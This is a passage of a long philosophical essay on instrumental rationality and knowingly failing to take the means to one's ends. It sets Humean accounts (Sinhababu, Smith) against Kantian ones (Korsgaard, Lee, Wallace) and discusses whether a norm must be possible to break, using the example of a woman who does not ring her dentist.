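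A Humean can make the two kinds of failure more alike by identifying a person's end with the object of her strongest lasting desire. The man in the restaurant would then have health as his end, know the means to it and not take them. But the Humean would have to give up the view that what someone wills is whatever her strongest desire moves her to do. Some things that people merely want would also count as their ends.

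### The agent's own standard

Sinhababu still has to explain why a person's success or failure should be measured by the lasting strength of their desires. His main argument is that our reasons don't change as quickly as our cravings. The recovering smoker wants a cigarette more in a bar than while jogging. If the momentary strength of a desire determined what was rational, walking into the bar would give him a better reason to smoke, but it doesn't.

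This is also why he advises Humeans not to derive reasons from motivation. If an act could be rational only when the agent was most motivated to do it, motivational force would again set the standard, and irrational action would be impossible. He would rather defend the Humean view of reasons because it fits our intuitions, including the intuition that some people have reasons others lack.

He denies introducing any outside standard for desires. A person may want anything, and his theory only adds up the desires she has, so in that sense the standard is entirely her own.

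Korsgaard can reply that the man's lasting desire for cake, with strength 4, and his present craving, with strength 8, are both his own, and that "take the means to your ends" doesn't require him to act on the weaker one. She is right, but the objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone who tells people to take the means to their ends must say what an end is. What someone wants across most situations is a better candidate than a craving that will soon pass.

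The greater difficulty for Sinhababu is that a lasting desire may itself be the problem. He supposes that Howard's aversion is so forceful because the needle is near. But suppose Howard has long dreaded injections, and would still choose to avoid them while sitting at home, picturing the needle and his sixtieth birthday equally clearly. Then his desire to avoid injections may well be the stronger of his lasting desires, and by Sinhababu's measure he is rational to refuse them, even though he agrees that he is choosing the lesser good. Likewise, an addict whose craving has become the strongest of his lasting desires would be rational to take heroin, however often he had resolved to quit.

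Sinhababu could accept both verdicts. A Humean may say that what Howard thinks is good for him affects what it is rational for him to do only if he also wants it enough. But Korsgaard mentions Howard's horror without saying that it flares up when the needle is near, and Sinhababu has an answer only for the version of Howard whose horror does flare up.

Vividness may not always distort. A person who has never had a toothache may discover during the first bad night how much she minds pain, and it would be odd to trust her calmer preference from the week before instead. Sinhababu could say that the night changed the lasting strength of her desire, or that her desire had always been stronger than she thought. Either may be true, but we would need an independent way to measure lasting strength to find out.

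### Desires that don't combine with beliefs

In Sinhababu's cases, each desire motivates the agent to take the means to its object, and one motivates too strongly. Michael Smith describes cases in which a desire doesn't motivate the agent to take the means at all. His man in front of the Picasso was an early example. In *Beyond Belief and Desire* (2011), Smith explains what such a man lacks.

Donald Davidson held that if someone wants to do x more than y, and believes he is free to do either, then he will do x if he does either intentionally. Smith thinks Carl Hempel's older account is better. It says that a desire and a belief about means produce action only if the agent has the capacity to put them together and exercises it on that occasion. Smith's example is John, who wants more than anything to get muscly and is certain that working out would do it. If John doesn't put the desire and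 the belief together, he won't form a desire to work out and won't go to the gym.

Smith uses a variation on the case to argue that this capacity is more than a label for the fact that people usually do what they want. John believes he could get muscly either by working out a lot or by working out less and taking pills. The pills are quicker, and he chooses them, though he doesn't care how long it takes. He may be fully rational and have picked one of two equally good methods. Or he may tend not to form desires for means that pay off late, so that only the pills ever attracted him. He behaves the same way in both cases, but if the pills had been unavailable, the fully rational John would still have gone to the gym, and the other might not have.

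Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, applies the idea to a case much like the man with the cake. A diner wants pleasant experiences but wants more strongly to be healthy, and he is looking at a delicious dish he knows is very unhealthy. His desire for pleasure combines with his beliefs about how to get it. But he is so absorbed in the look and smell of the food that his desire for health doesn't "hook up" with his beliefs about how to stay healthy, and he eats the dish.

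Smith calls the diner locally rational but globally irrational. Anyone who acts is locally rational, because acting requires combining a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. The diner is globally irrational because he doesn't satisfy his desires in proportion to their strength.

Smith gives no numbers, but we can use the earlier ones to compare his account with Sinhababu's. The man in the restaurant wants health with strength 6 and cake with strength 4. On Smith's account, if his desire for health fails to combine with his beliefs, it contributes nothing to refusing, so he eats the cake by 4 to 0, even if the sight of it doesn't strengthen his desire. On Sinhababu's account, the sight of the cake raises his desire for it to 8, and he eats it by 8 to 6. Now suppose a friend proposes abandoning the cake and leaving at once for a film, which he wants to see with strength 3. On Sinhababu's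 account, the case for leaving is 6 + 3 = 9, so he goes. On Smith's, it is only 3, so he stays and eats. In principle, then, one could find out which failure had occurred by seeing how strong an additional desire it took to make him leave.

Smith says outright that the diner knows he shouldn't eat. The diner may have drawn every relevant conclusion, including this one, and still not have formed the desire to refuse. Smith can describe the diner's thinking as complete, though it has not moved him. A man so absorbed in his food might instead have lost track of what he knows, but the case doesn't depend on that.

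Smith also distinguishes people who lack the capacity to combine desires with beliefs from people who have it and don't use it. Only those who lack it have an excuse. Some of the others could also have controlled themselves, and Smith counts their failure to do so as a further fault. The diner is an example if picturing his mother's disappointed face would have made him put down his fork. Howard, with his horror of needles, might belong to either group. If his horror makes him unable to connect his desire for a long life with the treatment, he is irrational but not to blame.

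Smith comes closer than Sinhababu to the failure that the woman's story seems to describe, since the diner's fault lies between an end and the means to it. But the end is still something he desires, not something he intends. Smith regards this as an advantage. Smith and Harcourt (2004) disagree about this point in their symposium, *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*. Smith argues that it is a mistake to treat instrumental rationality as a condition on choice or intention. He takes it to be coherence between what someone wants for its own sake and what she believes about means.

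Edward Harcourt replies that someone who wants an end but doesn't want what she believes is a necessary means to it need not be incoherent. He thinks Smith assumes that if I want something, I also want everything I know to be true of it. That seems false, since a man can want a cottage he knows is damp without wanting the damp. Harcourt also points to desires for things people know are impossible for them. A retired bus driver might wish he had been a concert pianist, and know that this would have taken ten years of scales, without wishing he had practised them. Harcourt concludes that the norms of instrumental rationality don't apply to desires as such.

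Harcourt raises a good objection to Smith's account of the norm, but it leaves Smith's account of what goes wrong when an agent violates the norm largely untouched. If desires and beliefs can fail to combine, perhaps intentions and beliefs can too. The woman's intention to save her tooth might fail to combine with her belief that she must now decide to ring. But a Humean who says this needs an account of what an intention is, and the strongest-desire view supplied only a desire stronger than the others.

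### What a Kantian can still object to

A Kantian may complain that both accounts make success and failure things that merely happen to a person. On these accounts, a person fails because the sight of a cake intensifies one desire, or because the smell of dinner keeps another from combining with a belief. Korsgaard says that drawing a conclusion differs from having a belief caused in you as jumping off a cliff differs from falling off it. She objects that empiricists such as Hume can't explain how the instrumental principle guides us. Wallace also holds that beliefs and desires are not enough without a capacity for active self-determination.

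This complaint applies less to Smith than to Sinhababu, because Smith's agents have a capacity and exercise it. But Smith describes the exercise of that capacity as another psychological state that helps cause the action. In *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, Cox (2020) names Smith as the most prominent defender of the thesis that a desire for a means consists partly of the desire and the belief that explain it. A Kantian will want to know what the agent does when she combines that desire and belief, rather than what happens in her.

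Korsgaard admits that this question could lead to a regress in her own view. If acting on a reason requires a further activity of reasoning, something must explain why that reasoning is an activity and not just an event. So this complaint counts against the Humeans only if a Kantian can answer the same question.

Korsgaard also thinks that addiction usually weakens the addict's control over what he does, and that he hides this failure from himself by telling himself that it is all right just this once. She compares him to older people who won't admit that they dozed off, and to someone who acts on a post-hypnotic suggestion and then makes up a plausible reason for it. On the view she attacks, the belief comes first. Addiction makes him believe that the heroin is consistent with his happiness, and he acts on that belief.

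This is a persuasive description of many lapses, but Sinhababu can accept it too. The craving intensifies, the addict reaches for the drug, and the excuse comes afterwards. The description does show that an excuse given at the time is weak evidence of a mistake. To learn whether the addict's belief led him to take the heroin, we would need to know whether he held it before the craving began.

Korsgaard's objection is much more ambitious. She argues that nobody could be required to take the means to her ends unless there were also norms for which ends she should adopt. If she is right, Sinhababu's theory is incomplete, however well it explains irrational action, because he deliberately avoids judging what people want. But her conclusion depends on her own account of where practical norms get their authority, and a Humean who rejects that account can still say that Howard goes wrong.

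The objection that matters most for the woman with the tooth is that neither Humean reply describes anyone who has willed an end, which on Korsgaard's view means committing oneself to bringing it about. By five to six, the woman would say she has decided to keep her tooth. Sinhababu and Smith can each explain how she could want to keep it more than anything and knowingly not ring. But to explain how she could fail to carry out her decision, a Humean would also have to say what deciding adds to wanting.

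## The Kantian view: willing an end commits the agent to the means

On the Kantian view, a person who decides to save a tooth commits herself to saving it, which someone who merely wants it saved has not done. She thereby also commits herself to the necessary means, and perhaps she can stay committed even when fear keeps her from acting. If so, the woman who doesn't ring by six fails a standard that she set for herself and that isn't just another of her desires. But it is hard to explain how anyone could commit herself to the means and still not take them, and Immanuel Kant's own statement of the idea seems to rule it out.

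### Kant's hypothetical imperative

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes two kinds of imperative, or command. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else that a person wills. For example, "If you mean to save the tooth, book a dentist today" does not bind someone who has decided to let the tooth go. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, whatever the person is after. The end of a hypothetical imperative need not be good. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are of equal worth, since each serves its purpose perfectly.

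Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives needed little explanation. He says that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. He calls this claim analytic, meaning that the concept of the subject already contains the predicate, as the concept of a bachelor contains being unmarried. To will something is to think of it as an effect of my own action, and so to think of myself as its cause, using some means or other. Suppose a woman wills to save her tooth, and her dental surgery tells her that the only way is to book an appointment today. She had to learn this from the surgery, so it isn't analytic. But once she knows it, Kant thinks we can infer that she wills the booking simply from the fact that she wills to save the tooth.

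The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Korsgaard in saying that Kant should have specified the means the person *believes* necessary. Someone who has never heard that exercise is good for him, for example, isn't irrational for not exercising.

The clause about reason's influence matters more. Without it, the claim would imply that nobody can will an end and fail to will the known means. Imperatives would then have no role, because Kant thinks they apply to a will that may or may not comply. On the usual reading, the clause limits the claim to people in so far as they are rational. A perfectly rational being always wills the means to its ends, so "ought" does not apply to it. Human beings sometimes fail to will the means, so for them doing so is a requirement. The woman ought to will the booking because she would will it if reason had decisive influence on her, though at five to six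 fear may influence her more.

Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, argues that this reading is wrong and that Kant was only describing what willing is. On Lee's account, someone who wills an end wills to do whatever is necessary for it, even if she doesn't yet know what that is. When she learns what is necessary, she wills that too, or she no longer counts as willing the end. The clause about reason then covers only ignorance, since people use reason to work out the means. Hypothetical imperatives are useful to people who don't know how to achieve their ends.

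Lee can cite some good evidence from Kant's later work. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant calls rules of skill theoretical principles, such as that anyone who would like to eat bread needs to build a mill. He also says it would be foolish to command people to seek their own happiness, because they already want it and only need to be shown how to get it. Lee also argues that the wide-scope norm applies to all agents whatever their ends, so it fits Kant's definition of a categorical imperative, but Kant says the moral law is the only one.

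On the other hand, "decisive influence on his actions" would be an odd way to describe knowing the means, because a person can know how to do something and be too frightened to do it. Kant also says that imperatives address people who sometimes know what is good and still don't do it. Lee replies that Kant had immorality in mind there, which may be right, but the usual reading fits the "decisive influence" clause more naturally. If Lee is right, Kant would agree with the strongest-desire view about the woman. On that view, at five to six she knows that she must ring but doesn't will to, so she doesn't will to save her tooth.

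### Korsgaard's account of willing

Korsgaard accepts the usual reading but thinks that the *Groundwork* doesn't explain why anyone should obey the instrumental principle. A perfectly rational being would ring the dentist, but that doesn't help the woman unless she has some reason to do as such a being would. Korsgaard finds a better explanation in Kant's mature view, which starts from the idea that willing an end is making oneself its cause.

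The woman could want her tooth saved without caring how it happened. If the infection cleared up by itself, she would have what she wanted. But if she wills to save it, she commits herself to doing so, and because she can only do it by some means, she commits herself to the means as well. Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that willing an end "just is committing yourself to realizing the end".

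Korsgaard describes this commitment as a law that a person gives herself. Calling it a law implies that she must be able to fall short of what she has decided, since otherwise deciding would be no different from being pushed about by her desires. It also implies that the decision is supposed to hold when she no longer feels like acting on it. If it lapsed whenever a stronger desire came along, it would add nothing to the desires she had before.

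Korsgaard holds that someone wills an end by giving herself this law, whether or not she obeys it. Timidity, idleness or depression can therefore keep her from taking the means while the law still binds her. In the earlier arithmetic, the woman's fear of the drill outweighed her wish to save the tooth by 12 to 9. Her decision settles what she is to do without adding to the strength of that wish, and her stronger fear may explain why she doesn't do it.

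Korsgaard often describes a person as backing up from her desires before deciding whether to act on them. Pendlebury (2025) reports that critics object to this image because it makes desires seem like alien impulses, unfit to be even provisional reasons, though some of them doubt that Korsgaard really means this. The objection matters here because if fear were merely a force acting on the woman, her silence would be less like a failure of hers and more like being held back from the phone. But she fears something that really will hurt, and she can count that against calling. If she decides on that basis not to ring, her silence is something she does.

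### Why knowing the norm is not enough

A rationalist, in Korsgaard's sense, thinks it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends, and that a rational person knows this fact and acts on it. Korsgaard objects that such a person would need some way of getting from the fact to the action. She borrows the structure of her argument from an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll.

In Carroll's dialogue, a Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true, but the Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. More premises of this kind won't help, because he lacks the habit of moving from premises to conclusions.

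Suppose the woman learns that she ought to take the means to her ends, and agrees. At five to six she asks why she should apply this to the phone. A rationalist may reply that there is another fact, that she ought to apply the first one, but then she has two facts to apply. Giving her the new end of being instrumentally rational doesn't help either, because if her trouble is that she doesn't take the means to her ends, she won't take the means to this one.

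The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a reply for the rationalist. On this reply, for a fact to be normative just is for it to require something of you, so somebody who grants that she ought to ring and then asks why she should do what she ought has not understood the word "ought". This is a good answer to a person who wants a reason, but the woman may not be asking for one. She may understand exactly what she ought to do and still not ring.

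Korsgaard is right that knowing a norm and following it are different things, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact to know. A rationalist could say that people also have a capacity to act on such facts, much as Michael Smith's Humean agents have a capacity to combine desires with beliefs, and that the woman isn't exercising hers. The regress refutes only a rationalist who thinks that knowing a norm is enough to make someone follow it.

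One can also ask Korsgaard why the woman should apply the law she has given herself. Citing another law would restart the regress, so Korsgaard seems to need to say that applying the law is part of having given it. That would stop the regress, but it would also mean that a woman who doesn't apply the law hasn't given it to herself, and so hasn't willed to save her tooth.

### A commitment that is not carried out

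The main difficulty for the Kantian view is that if willing the end includes willing the means, then anyone who doesn't will the means doesn't will the end. The Kantian would then agree with the Humean that the woman at five to six had only a wish, but with a more demanding idea of what she lacked. Lee and Finlay accept this result.

Lee supports this view by imagining a man who announces that he will build muscle. The man says he knows this requires exercise and that he won't exercise because he doesn't feel like it, yet he still insists that he will build muscle. It is hard to hear this as an expression of will, and the man, like Raz's cheerful car buyer, seems not to understand what he is saying.

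The best answer is to distinguish making a commitment from carrying it out. A man who promises to return a ladder on Sunday and leaves it in his garage has still promised, and he has let his neighbour down because he promised. Likewise, the woman committed herself to the means when she decided to save the tooth, and she is still committed to them at five to six. Willing the end includes the means in the sense that she has assigned them to herself, but it doesn't include taking them.

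The comparison with promising works only up to a point. Only the neighbour can release the man with the ladder from his promise, whereas the woman made her commitment to herself and can drop it whenever she likes, without telling anyone. So a Kantian who says her commitment persisted needs to explain how it differs from one she has quietly abandoned.

One difference between the cases is that Lee's man has ruled out exercise, while the woman just hasn't got round to ringing. She has picked up the phone twice and put it down again. A person who rules out the only means to an end has normally given up the end, whatever he says about it. On the looser definition, not intending the means is enough for instrumental incoherence, and it is much easier to believe that someone is still committed to an end when she merely doesn't intend the means than when she flatly refuses to take them.

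Her related plans are also evidence of whether she has abandoned the end. People who abandon an end usually undo their preparations. She would move the money back into savings and start wondering what a false tooth costs. If she is still planning a week of soup, she regards the treatment as settled. A few minutes is too short to show much of this, so most of the evidence would have to come from earlier in the week and from what she thinks afterwards. At ten past six, a person who changed her mind can say so with some relief, while the woman thinks that she had something to do and didn't do it.

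Another test is to ask what she would do if the obstacle went away. Suppose the receptionist rings her at two minutes to six to ask whether she wants the appointment. If she has given up on getting the tooth treated, she will say no. If she says yes at once, she probably had the end all along and just couldn't take the first step. The strongest-desire view, with the numbers given earlier, predicts that she will say no, because the drill is as painful as ever and 12 is still greater than 9. However, the test is informative only if she accepts, since she might decline because the same fear still stops her, whether or not she remains committed.

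None of these signs is conclusive, since a determined Humean can say that she says yes because she is embarrassed to refuse, and buys the soup because it is cheap. Korsgaard's distinction shows that it is at least possible, without contradiction, to will an end and knowingly fail to take the means. Whether this woman does so depends on facts about her that can't be settled by a definition of willing.

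### Ends that a person does not endorse

Korsgaard thinks commitment to an end involves more than being set on it. She argues that a person who wills an end must also think it good in some way and see a reason to pursue it. Wallace agrees that commitment separates intending from wanting, but he denies that it has to involve any such approval.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that a choice must involve a general principle about one's reasons, because otherwise nothing would count as failing to follow through. Wallace replies that a plan is enough. He imagines resolving, out of spite, to burn all his roommate's books. In the example, he doesn't think this would be best, and he may not see anything good about it, but he has still committed himself to doing it. If he burns the other books and forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen, he has failed to do what he set out to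 do. His plan to burn all the books makes this a failure, even if he accepts no principle that book-burning is justified.

Wallace also thinks Korsgaard can't easily explain akrasia. In the same book, she says that a weak-willed person makes an exception of the moment or the case. If this means that he accepts a principle permitting the exception, he is no longer acting against his own judgement. If it means that he violates a principle he still accepts, he has chosen something without accepting a principle in its favour, so choosing isn't the same as endorsing.

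A comparison with belief makes Wallace's view more plausible. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is paradoxical to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". To believe something is to be committed to its truth. By contrast, someone who says "I really ought to go to the office, but I'm going to stay at home" may be weak or lazy, but the remark is not paradoxical. If choosing an end meant endorsing it, this remark should sound as strange as Moore's.

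Korsgaard's strongest opposing argument is that to stay committed to an end despite distraction and weakness, I need something to tell myself about why I am pursuing it, beyond the fact that I wanted it yesterday. She considers a "heroic existentialist", who pursues an end merely because he has chosen it, and doubts that such a person is possible. Wallace answers that the existentialist can tell himself he has resolved to burn the books, which is more than saying he wanted to burn them yesterday. This resolution doesn't justify burning them, but Wallace sees no reason why people should be psychologically unable to carry out an intention they can't justify. For example, people often keep flicking through television channels long after they have seen that nothing is on.

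Wallace concedes that someone pursuing an end they don't endorse can overcome external obstacles more easily than internal ones. The man who wants rum against his better judgement may drive to a third shop after finding the first closed and the second sold out. But the book-burner will almost certainly stop if he becomes interested in a football game on television, because by then the spite that drove him will have faded.

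This suggests that ends people don't endorse are poor candidates for this kind of failure. When the book-burner sits down to watch the game, he has probably dropped his end rather than failed to pursue it. A commitment is more likely to outlast the mood behind it when the person thinks the end worthwhile, as the woman does about her tooth. So Korsgaard may be right about most commitments that persist without being carried out, even if Wallace is right that a person can be committed to an end without endorsing it. The norm applies whether or not the agent endorses the end, since the book-burner would be just as incoherent if he remained set on burning every book but didn't fetch the ones in the kitchen. Wallace therefore needs an explanation of this irrationality that doesn't depend on endorsement, and he looks for it in the book-burner's beliefs.

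### The single lapse

Korsgaard also argues for the authority of the instrumental norm in another way. If I "always allow myself to be derailed by timidity, idleness, or depression", she writes, then I never really will an end. My desire for the end and the desires that draw me away from it alternate, and nothing that happens is my doing. My will is then no different from the impulses in me, and I don't exist as an agent.

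The argument is persuasive about someone who always fails to follow through. If someone decided on a new career every morning, dropped it by lunch, and treated meals and appointments the same way, we would have little reason to say they made decisions at all. But the woman has failed to make only one phone call. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kolodny and Robert Shaver object that the argument gives her a reason to comply only if she has lapsed so often that another lapse would threaten her standing as an agent. If she pays her bills and gets to work on time, then on this objection the argument gives her no reason to call the dentist.

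A defender of Korsgaard might reply that if fear is a good enough excuse today, it seems to be good enough whenever the woman is afraid, and a person who accepted that rule might never will anything difficult. This reply has some force if she tells herself that it is all right not to ring, but less if she thinks it isn't all right and still doesn't ring, because then she hasn't accepted any such rule. It also isn't obvious that accepting the rule would undermine her agency, since people who are brave about everything except dentists still function well enough as agents.

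The argument is more convincing as part of an account of what willing is. Because the woman carries out most of her commitments, we can say that she had this one and failed to carry it out. If she never did anything she had decided on, we would have no grounds for distinguishing her decisions from wishes. Knowing failure may therefore be possible only as an exception. This doesn't explain why a particular exception is irrational, so Korsgaard has to rely on the idea that the woman is breaking a law of her own.

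### Whether the norm can stand alone

Many philosophers accept the instrumental norm but are sceptical of any further requirement, such as one of prudence or morality. If Korsgaard is right that there must also be norms for ends, this position is incoherent. She argues that the instrumental norm applies only to ends that someone wills, and that willing an end requires thinking there is a reason for it that will still hold when one's mood changes. If there were no such reasons, the thought that sustains a commitment would always be mistaken. Only a series of desires would remain, and the norm doesn't apply to desires.

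The strength of this argument depends on what one thinks the norm does. If it passes reasons along from ends to means, so that a reason to save the tooth becomes a reason to ring, then it can't be the only truth about practical reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if nothing ever gives us a reason for an end, there is nothing to pass along, and so there are no practical reasons at all.

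But the wide-scope norm doesn't transmit anything from the end to the means, and a person can violate it while pursuing a worthless end. Wallace's comparison with logic helps here, since nobody thinks logic can constrain our beliefs only if there is some particular proposition we all must believe. A Kantian may reply that consistency matters in beliefs because beliefs aim at truth, and that coherent intentions would be pointless unless intentions also aimed at something. This is a fair challenge, but one could answer that intentions aim at getting things done, and the woman who intends to save her tooth without ringing won't save it.

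Even if a person must see some reason for her end, it also doesn't follow that some ends are required. The woman may see a good reason to save her tooth without being required to save it. Even the heroic existentialist accepts a norm of sorts, that one has reason to pursue what one has chosen. Korsgaard doubts that he is possible, and her argument gives her a reason to. If he is possible, her demand for a norm about ends is easy to satisfy, and satisfying it does not bring us close to morality.

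Even so, her argument puts pressure on people who accept the instrumental norm because it seems less mysterious than the others. Millgram (2022), in *Practical Nihilism*, describes the argument as an attack from two sides, which forces someone who believes only in instrumental reason either to accept categorical reasons too or to give up instrumental ones. A Kantian can adapt his arguments against the nihilist, who thinks there is no practical reason at all, to show that there are categorical reasons. The nihilist can use his objections to the Kantian against him. If he asks what could make it true that people ought to care about others, the nihilist will ask what could make it true that they ought to take the means to their ends.

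Korsgaard thinks the man has to accept the Kantian view, because no one could live by nihilism. Millgram replies that someone could live by practical nihilism, the thesis that there is no such thing as rationally figuring out what to do. If this is a real option, Korsgaard has at most shown that the man must choose between the Kantian view and nihilism, and she needs a further argument against nihilism.

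Millgram argues, in part, that people are remarkably bad at means-end reasoning and hardly notice. For centuries doctors gave treatments that didn't work, though they cared a great deal about curing their patients. He suggests that they weren't interested enough in whether the treatments worked to check. He doesn't think we have improved as much as we suppose. Surgeons used to inject cement into fractured bones. When two careful studies found this no better than a placebo, some of them testified at a conference that they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient. At least people in medicine now count their failures, which nobody does in most other areas of life.

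This evidence doesn't bear very directly on the instrumental norm. A doctor who believed bleeding was necessary to cure a fever, and bled his patient, was coherent. In Korsgaard's terms, he made a mistake. *Practical Nihilism* anticipates this reply with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone might always add seven and five to get eleven, but carry digits correctly in longer sums. His answers would make sense given his errors, but no one would say he has a special kind of arithmetical reason. Millgram thinks it equally silly to credit people with reasons for action because what they do makes sense given their false beliefs.

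Perhaps so, but the instrumental norm concerns only whether the doctor's attitudes fitted together, not whether he had a good reason to bleed his patient. The evidence may show that means-end reasoning is rarer and worse than we like to think, but it doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Millgram himself grants that parts of his argument describe what our mental equipment is for, and that such descriptions depend on our being competent at means-end reasoning.

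He is still right that Korsgaard's argument works by elimination and so has to rule out nihilism. But this does little to help a Humean who wants to say that the woman went wrong on Thursday. If the nihilist is right, neither ringing nor failing to ring would count as reasoning well or badly.

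## Whether a norm must be possible to break

Korsgaard's argument against the Humean depends on the general claim that a principle is a norm for an agent only if the agent could fail to follow it. The claim is easy to accept at first. If an apple fell faster than our law of gravity predicts, we would have to correct the law. But when a driver keeps to the left on Route 66, nobody concludes that Americans may drive on the left. *The Error Condition* (Fix 2019) uses examples like these to distinguish norms from descriptions. A norm, unlike a description, still holds when people depart from it.

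The driver example shows that a norm can still apply when someone violates it, but it doesn't establish that a norm must be possible to violate. Perhaps people could follow a rule that they are unable to break.

### What the condition could mean

*Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (Lavin 2004) distinguishes several readings of the condition that a norm must be possible to break. They are easiest to see in a game. Suppose a girl plays chess on a website that rejects illegal moves. Is she subject to the rule that bishops move only diagonally?

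- On the logical reading, an agent is subject to a principle only if some kind of action would violate it. The girl is subject to the rule, because moving a bishop straight ahead would break it, and people sometimes do that at ordinary boards.
- On the weak reading, the agent must also be able to do the violating action herself, for whatever reason. The girl is not subject to the rule, but a beginner at an ordinary board is, even if she would only ever break it by mistaking a bishop for a pawn.
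- On the strong reading, the agent must be able to violate the principle through a genuinely practical error, and not just because she believes something false. The beginner is subject to the rule only if she could recognise the bishop and still move it straight ahead.

Korsgaard needs the strong reading, because she reaches her conclusion only by setting mistakes aside. Suppose the will of the woman with the infected tooth is always her strongest desire. She can still mistakenly rely on salt water to cure the infection, and so fail to take effective means. On the weak reading, this is enough to make her subject to a norm of taking effective means, though not to a norm of taking the means she believes necessary.

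The logical reading is easier for the Humean to satisfy, but how much easier depends on why nobody can knowingly fail the norm. If people act on their strongest desire only because human psychology happens to work that way, we can imagine creatures built differently who would violate the norm, and that may be all the logical reading requires. But if "willing" just means being moved by one's strongest desire, no possible agent could will an end without willing the known means, so even the logical reading is not satisfied.

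### The agent who never goes wrong

Lavin rejects the weak and strong readings, partly because of what they imply about a perfectly rational agent. According to Fix, who quotes him at length, Lavin means a person, not a god, whose will leads only to correct action, and not by accident, though she might never have acquired such a will.

Suppose that twenty years later the woman with the tooth, who used to dread dentists, has trained herself until she always does what her ends require. At five to six she sees that she must ring, and she rings for that reason. She seems to be doing what other people do when they follow the instrumental norm, only more reliably. Yet the weak and strong readings seem to imply that the norm no longer applies to her, because she can't go wrong. It would be odd if she had stopped being subject to the norm by becoming so good at following it.

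Someone might object that a perfectly rational agent could still go wrong in unusual circumstances, such as after a week without sleep. Lavin replies that if the agent, as she is now, would go wrong in some circumstances and only chance keeps her out of them, then it is an accident that she doesn't go wrong. So she isn't perfectly rational.

Korsgaard accepts the consequence that Lavin finds odd. In a footnote that Fix quotes, she says that we can't think of even a perfectly rational will as guided by reason unless we think of it as able to resist reason. A less drastic defence would be to weaken the condition, so that a norm applies to an agent only if she could break it at some time in her life. The trained woman would then be subject to the norm, because she was once able to break it and might become able to again if illness or grief undid her training. Someone whose will is by nature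 her strongest desire would not be subject to it. So the perfectly rational agent is a counterexample to the condition as people usually state it, but perhaps not to every version that Korsgaard could use.

Lavin aims his other argument more directly at Korsgaard. She is a constitutivist, meaning she derives the norms of action from what acting is. On her view, to be able to act is partly to be able to follow the instrumental norm. But if a norm must be possible to break, then to be able to act is also partly to be able to break it. In that case, nothing in the nature of acting favours following the norm over breaking it. Lavin thinks a power to resist reason makes no more sense than a capacity not to see.

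He therefore proposes a substitute, the "practical defect constraint", on which each kind of practical thought has its own kind of practical defect. The defect of means-end thinking is presumably to intend an end, see what it requires, and not intend that. A norm for such thinking presupposes that this defect exists as a kind, but not that every thinker could have it. The trained woman is no problem for this constraint, because the norm she follows has its characteristic defect even if she will never show it.

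This helps the Humean less than one might expect. If the will is by definition the strongest desire, nobody's means-end thinking can have this defect. Every failure to take the means would come from ignorance, false belief or bad luck, not from a fault peculiar to practical thought. Korsgaard could therefore restate her objection so that it concerns means-end thinking in general, without claiming that each person must be able to fail.

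### Two kinds of "can"

Fix thinks that Lavin has found a real problem but blamed the wrong feature of the condition. Fix locates the problem in the word "can". Suppose that following a norm and breaking it were both things a person has the power to do, like standing and sitting. There are then two possibilities:

- She has a separate power for each. She then needs to know which power to use. But she could follow or break any answer to that question too, so every instruction comes down to "follow the norm or break it", which nobody can fail to do.
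- She has a single power to do both. The instruction that goes with it is "follow the norm and break it", which nobody can carry out.

Either way, there are no norms for action. Fix thinks this argument also refutes the logical reading that Lavin keeps, because on that reading a violation is still something some possible agent has the power to commit.

The solution is to stop treating errors as exercises of a power. Fix quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's observation that someone who can spell can also misspell, but that being able to misspell isn't a second skill. Similarly, anyone who can walk can trip, but tripping is something that can happen while she walks rather than another power she exercises. Rocks and goldfish can't trip, because they can't walk.

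Some of these errors don't come from false beliefs. Fix takes an example from J. L. Austin, in which a sergeant orders a right turn and a soldier turns left, even though he is paying attention and knows his right from his left. Fix concludes that a principle is a norm for someone's action only if the person can make a basic practical error of this sort in that action.

This makes knowing failure seem less strange. If the woman can knowingly fail to ring, she needs no special power to defy her own ends, just as she needs none to misspell "receptionist". But Fix explicitly sets aside how people deviate intentionally, so whether his account covers her depends on whether her silence is more like a slip or a choice. It isn't much like a slip, since she has picked up the phone twice and put it down again.

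Fix's condition still requires that the agent herself be able to go wrong, so he also needs an answer to Lavin's perfectly rational agent. He distinguishes errors caused by a defect in the agent's abilities from errors caused by outside circumstances. For example, someone perfectly skilled at building sandcastles might build one further up the beach than the sea has ever reached, only for an undiscovered underwater volcano to send a wave that washes it away. She has failed through no fault of her own. Even a perfectly rational human being can fail in this way, because nobody can foresee and control everything.

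It is hard to see how the builder has violated the instrumental norm, though. She intended everything she believed necessary, and she was no more incoherent than someone whose phone line goes dead. Fix's answer works much better if the norm is about success, and he defends such a norm elsewhere. *The Instrumental Rule* (2020) argues that the rule is to take means that actually suffice for one's end, whereas nearly everyone assumes it is to intend the means one believes necessary. Fix claims that his rule explains everything the usual one does, as well as some standards for exercising the will that the usual one leaves out.

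The sandcastle builder breaks that rule, and so does Korsgaard's drinker who mixes a martini with vinegar. The rule has some appeal, since people who act want to get things done, not just to have attitudes that fit together. But it doesn't separate the drinker from someone who knows what is in the glass, which is the distinction that matters for knowing failure.

Fix's version of the condition also helps the Humean. A person whose will is always her strongest desire can still trip, misdial or turn left when she means to turn right. She therefore satisfies the condition, and can be subject to his rule, even if she never knowingly fails to take the means to her ends. So Korsgaard's conclusion follows only if a norm must be possible to break knowingly, not just by mistake.

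### Finlay's dilemma

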